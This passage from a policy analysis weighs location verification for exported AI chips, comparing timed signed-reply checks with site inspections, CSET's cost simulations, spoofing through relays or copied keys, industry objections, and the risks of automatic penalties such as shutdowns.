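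Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether machines work, and suggest requesting signed proof of identity from a sample of chips. A non-working replica would fail immediately. A working decoy could fetch the signature from the real chip in China, so the inspector should also connect a trusted device to the machine with a short cable and time a quick signed reply.

Advance notice can also make an inspection less useful. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version of the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be a surprise, and that an operator with notice can move incriminating equipment away first. Suspicious behavior during an inspection also doesn't establish whether chips were diverted. Mollman reports that Huang told senators Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections at which Megaspeed's staff seemed not to want some boxes examined.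 Huang also said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

Timed checks and inspections have different weaknesses. A server with a copied key can pass the timed check, but an inspector may notice that the rack beside it is empty. How much an inspection helps depends on what prompts it. Suppose a smuggler has a 10% chance of beating the timed check and a 20% chance of fooling an inspector, and the two are independent. If inspectors visit every site regardless of alarms, the smuggler escapes 2% of the time. If they visit only after an alarm, the smuggler escapes 28% of the time, 10% by never raising an alarm and 18% by raising one and then fooling the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald recommend timed checks as a continuous first line of detection, along with periodic video inspections, and site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. The periodic inspections matter because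 they can reach smugglers who have beaten the timed check.

### CSET's cost comparison

Timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of CSET's more than 10 million simulated scenarios. CSET also concludes that timed checks will scale better as the number of chips grows, and that regulators could deploy them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

The result held under a wide range of assumptions, but all the scenarios come from one model. Anyone building such a model has to assume how often timed checks catch smugglers who try to beat them, because nobody has published trials with relayed AI chips. Finding more chips per dollar also doesn't mean finding more chips in total. If $1 million of timed checks found 100 diverted chips and $10 million of inspections found 500, the timed checks would be twice as cost-effective but would find 400 fewer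 chips.

CSET says that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its effectiveness and net value and have received too little attention. CSET expects the method to help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

Avellar and Grunewald put more weight on the added cost, arguing that a check can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as evasion is expensive enough. Whether it is expensive enough depends on the size of the operation. At the top of IAPS's price range, a fibre line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk costs about $117,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Spread over 10,000 smuggled chips, that is $140 per chip, which would deter nobody. For a single server with eight chips, it is about $175,000 per chip, several times what the chip is worth.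 An imperfect check therefore deters small smugglers more than large ones, although Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings.

### What the industry objects to

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they wanted a full review of feasibility and standards first and warned that the measures could cost too much "without achieving [their] stated goals". Trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes mandatory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the same groups oppose the deployment that would supply the evidence.

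The industry is right that the evidence on spoofing is thin, but trials with a few dozen relayed chips could supply much of what is missing. Only the rarer problems, such as network faults that make whole sites fail, need a large deployment to measure, and that deployment could run without penalties.

Another objection is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report on them and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill is not a viable solution and risks doing more harm than good. Laboratory tests cannot measure trust, but buyers are probably more likely to lose it if a failed check can stop their chips than if it leads to a phone call.

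Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might not want to for much longer. The November 2026 rules suggest that it still does, but it is less certain that its staff can pursue the alarms. Under the version of the bill that the Action Fund describes, chip companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. If the rules do not say how many failed or missed checks amount to credible evidence, a company could wait a long time before reporting a valuable customer.

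### Leads and automatic penalties

A check that is moderately hard to spoof is good enough to produce leads. AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure check could give officials an early signal and help them choose where to look. At four hours each, the 100 false alarms would take 400 hours to clear up, and the honest owners would lose little. When a smuggler beats the check, the regulator is no worse off than before, as long as it keeps using tips, trade records and intelligence and does not treat the pass as proof.

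Automatic penalties are much harder to justify. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* separates oversight (finding out whether chips have moved) from rule enforcement, which can include making chips less useful in restricted regions. If a chip shuts down whenever it fails a check, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would stop about ten chips per period in a 10,000-chip training run. Chips in such a run work in step, so losing even one can interrupt the rest. An attacker could also shut down chips that haven't moved by flooding the landmarks with traffic. The penalty wouldn't stop a smuggler with a copied key, because the smuggled chips would still pass the check.

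The Action Fund says the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a set area). A fine is easier to reverse than a shutdown, but with 100 diverted chips in the fleet, a regulator that fined the owner of every flagged chip would be wrong more than half the time. Investigating first would avoid most of those mistakes.

Strong resistance to spoofing also matters if the regulator rewards companies whose chips pass. The Action Fund argues that location checks would let the United States export more chips to trusted partners. Suppose officials approve another 50,000 chips for a company because its first 10,000 have passed every check for a year. If those 10,000 are in China and a server with copied keys is answering for them, the checks have helped the smuggler obtain 50,000 more.
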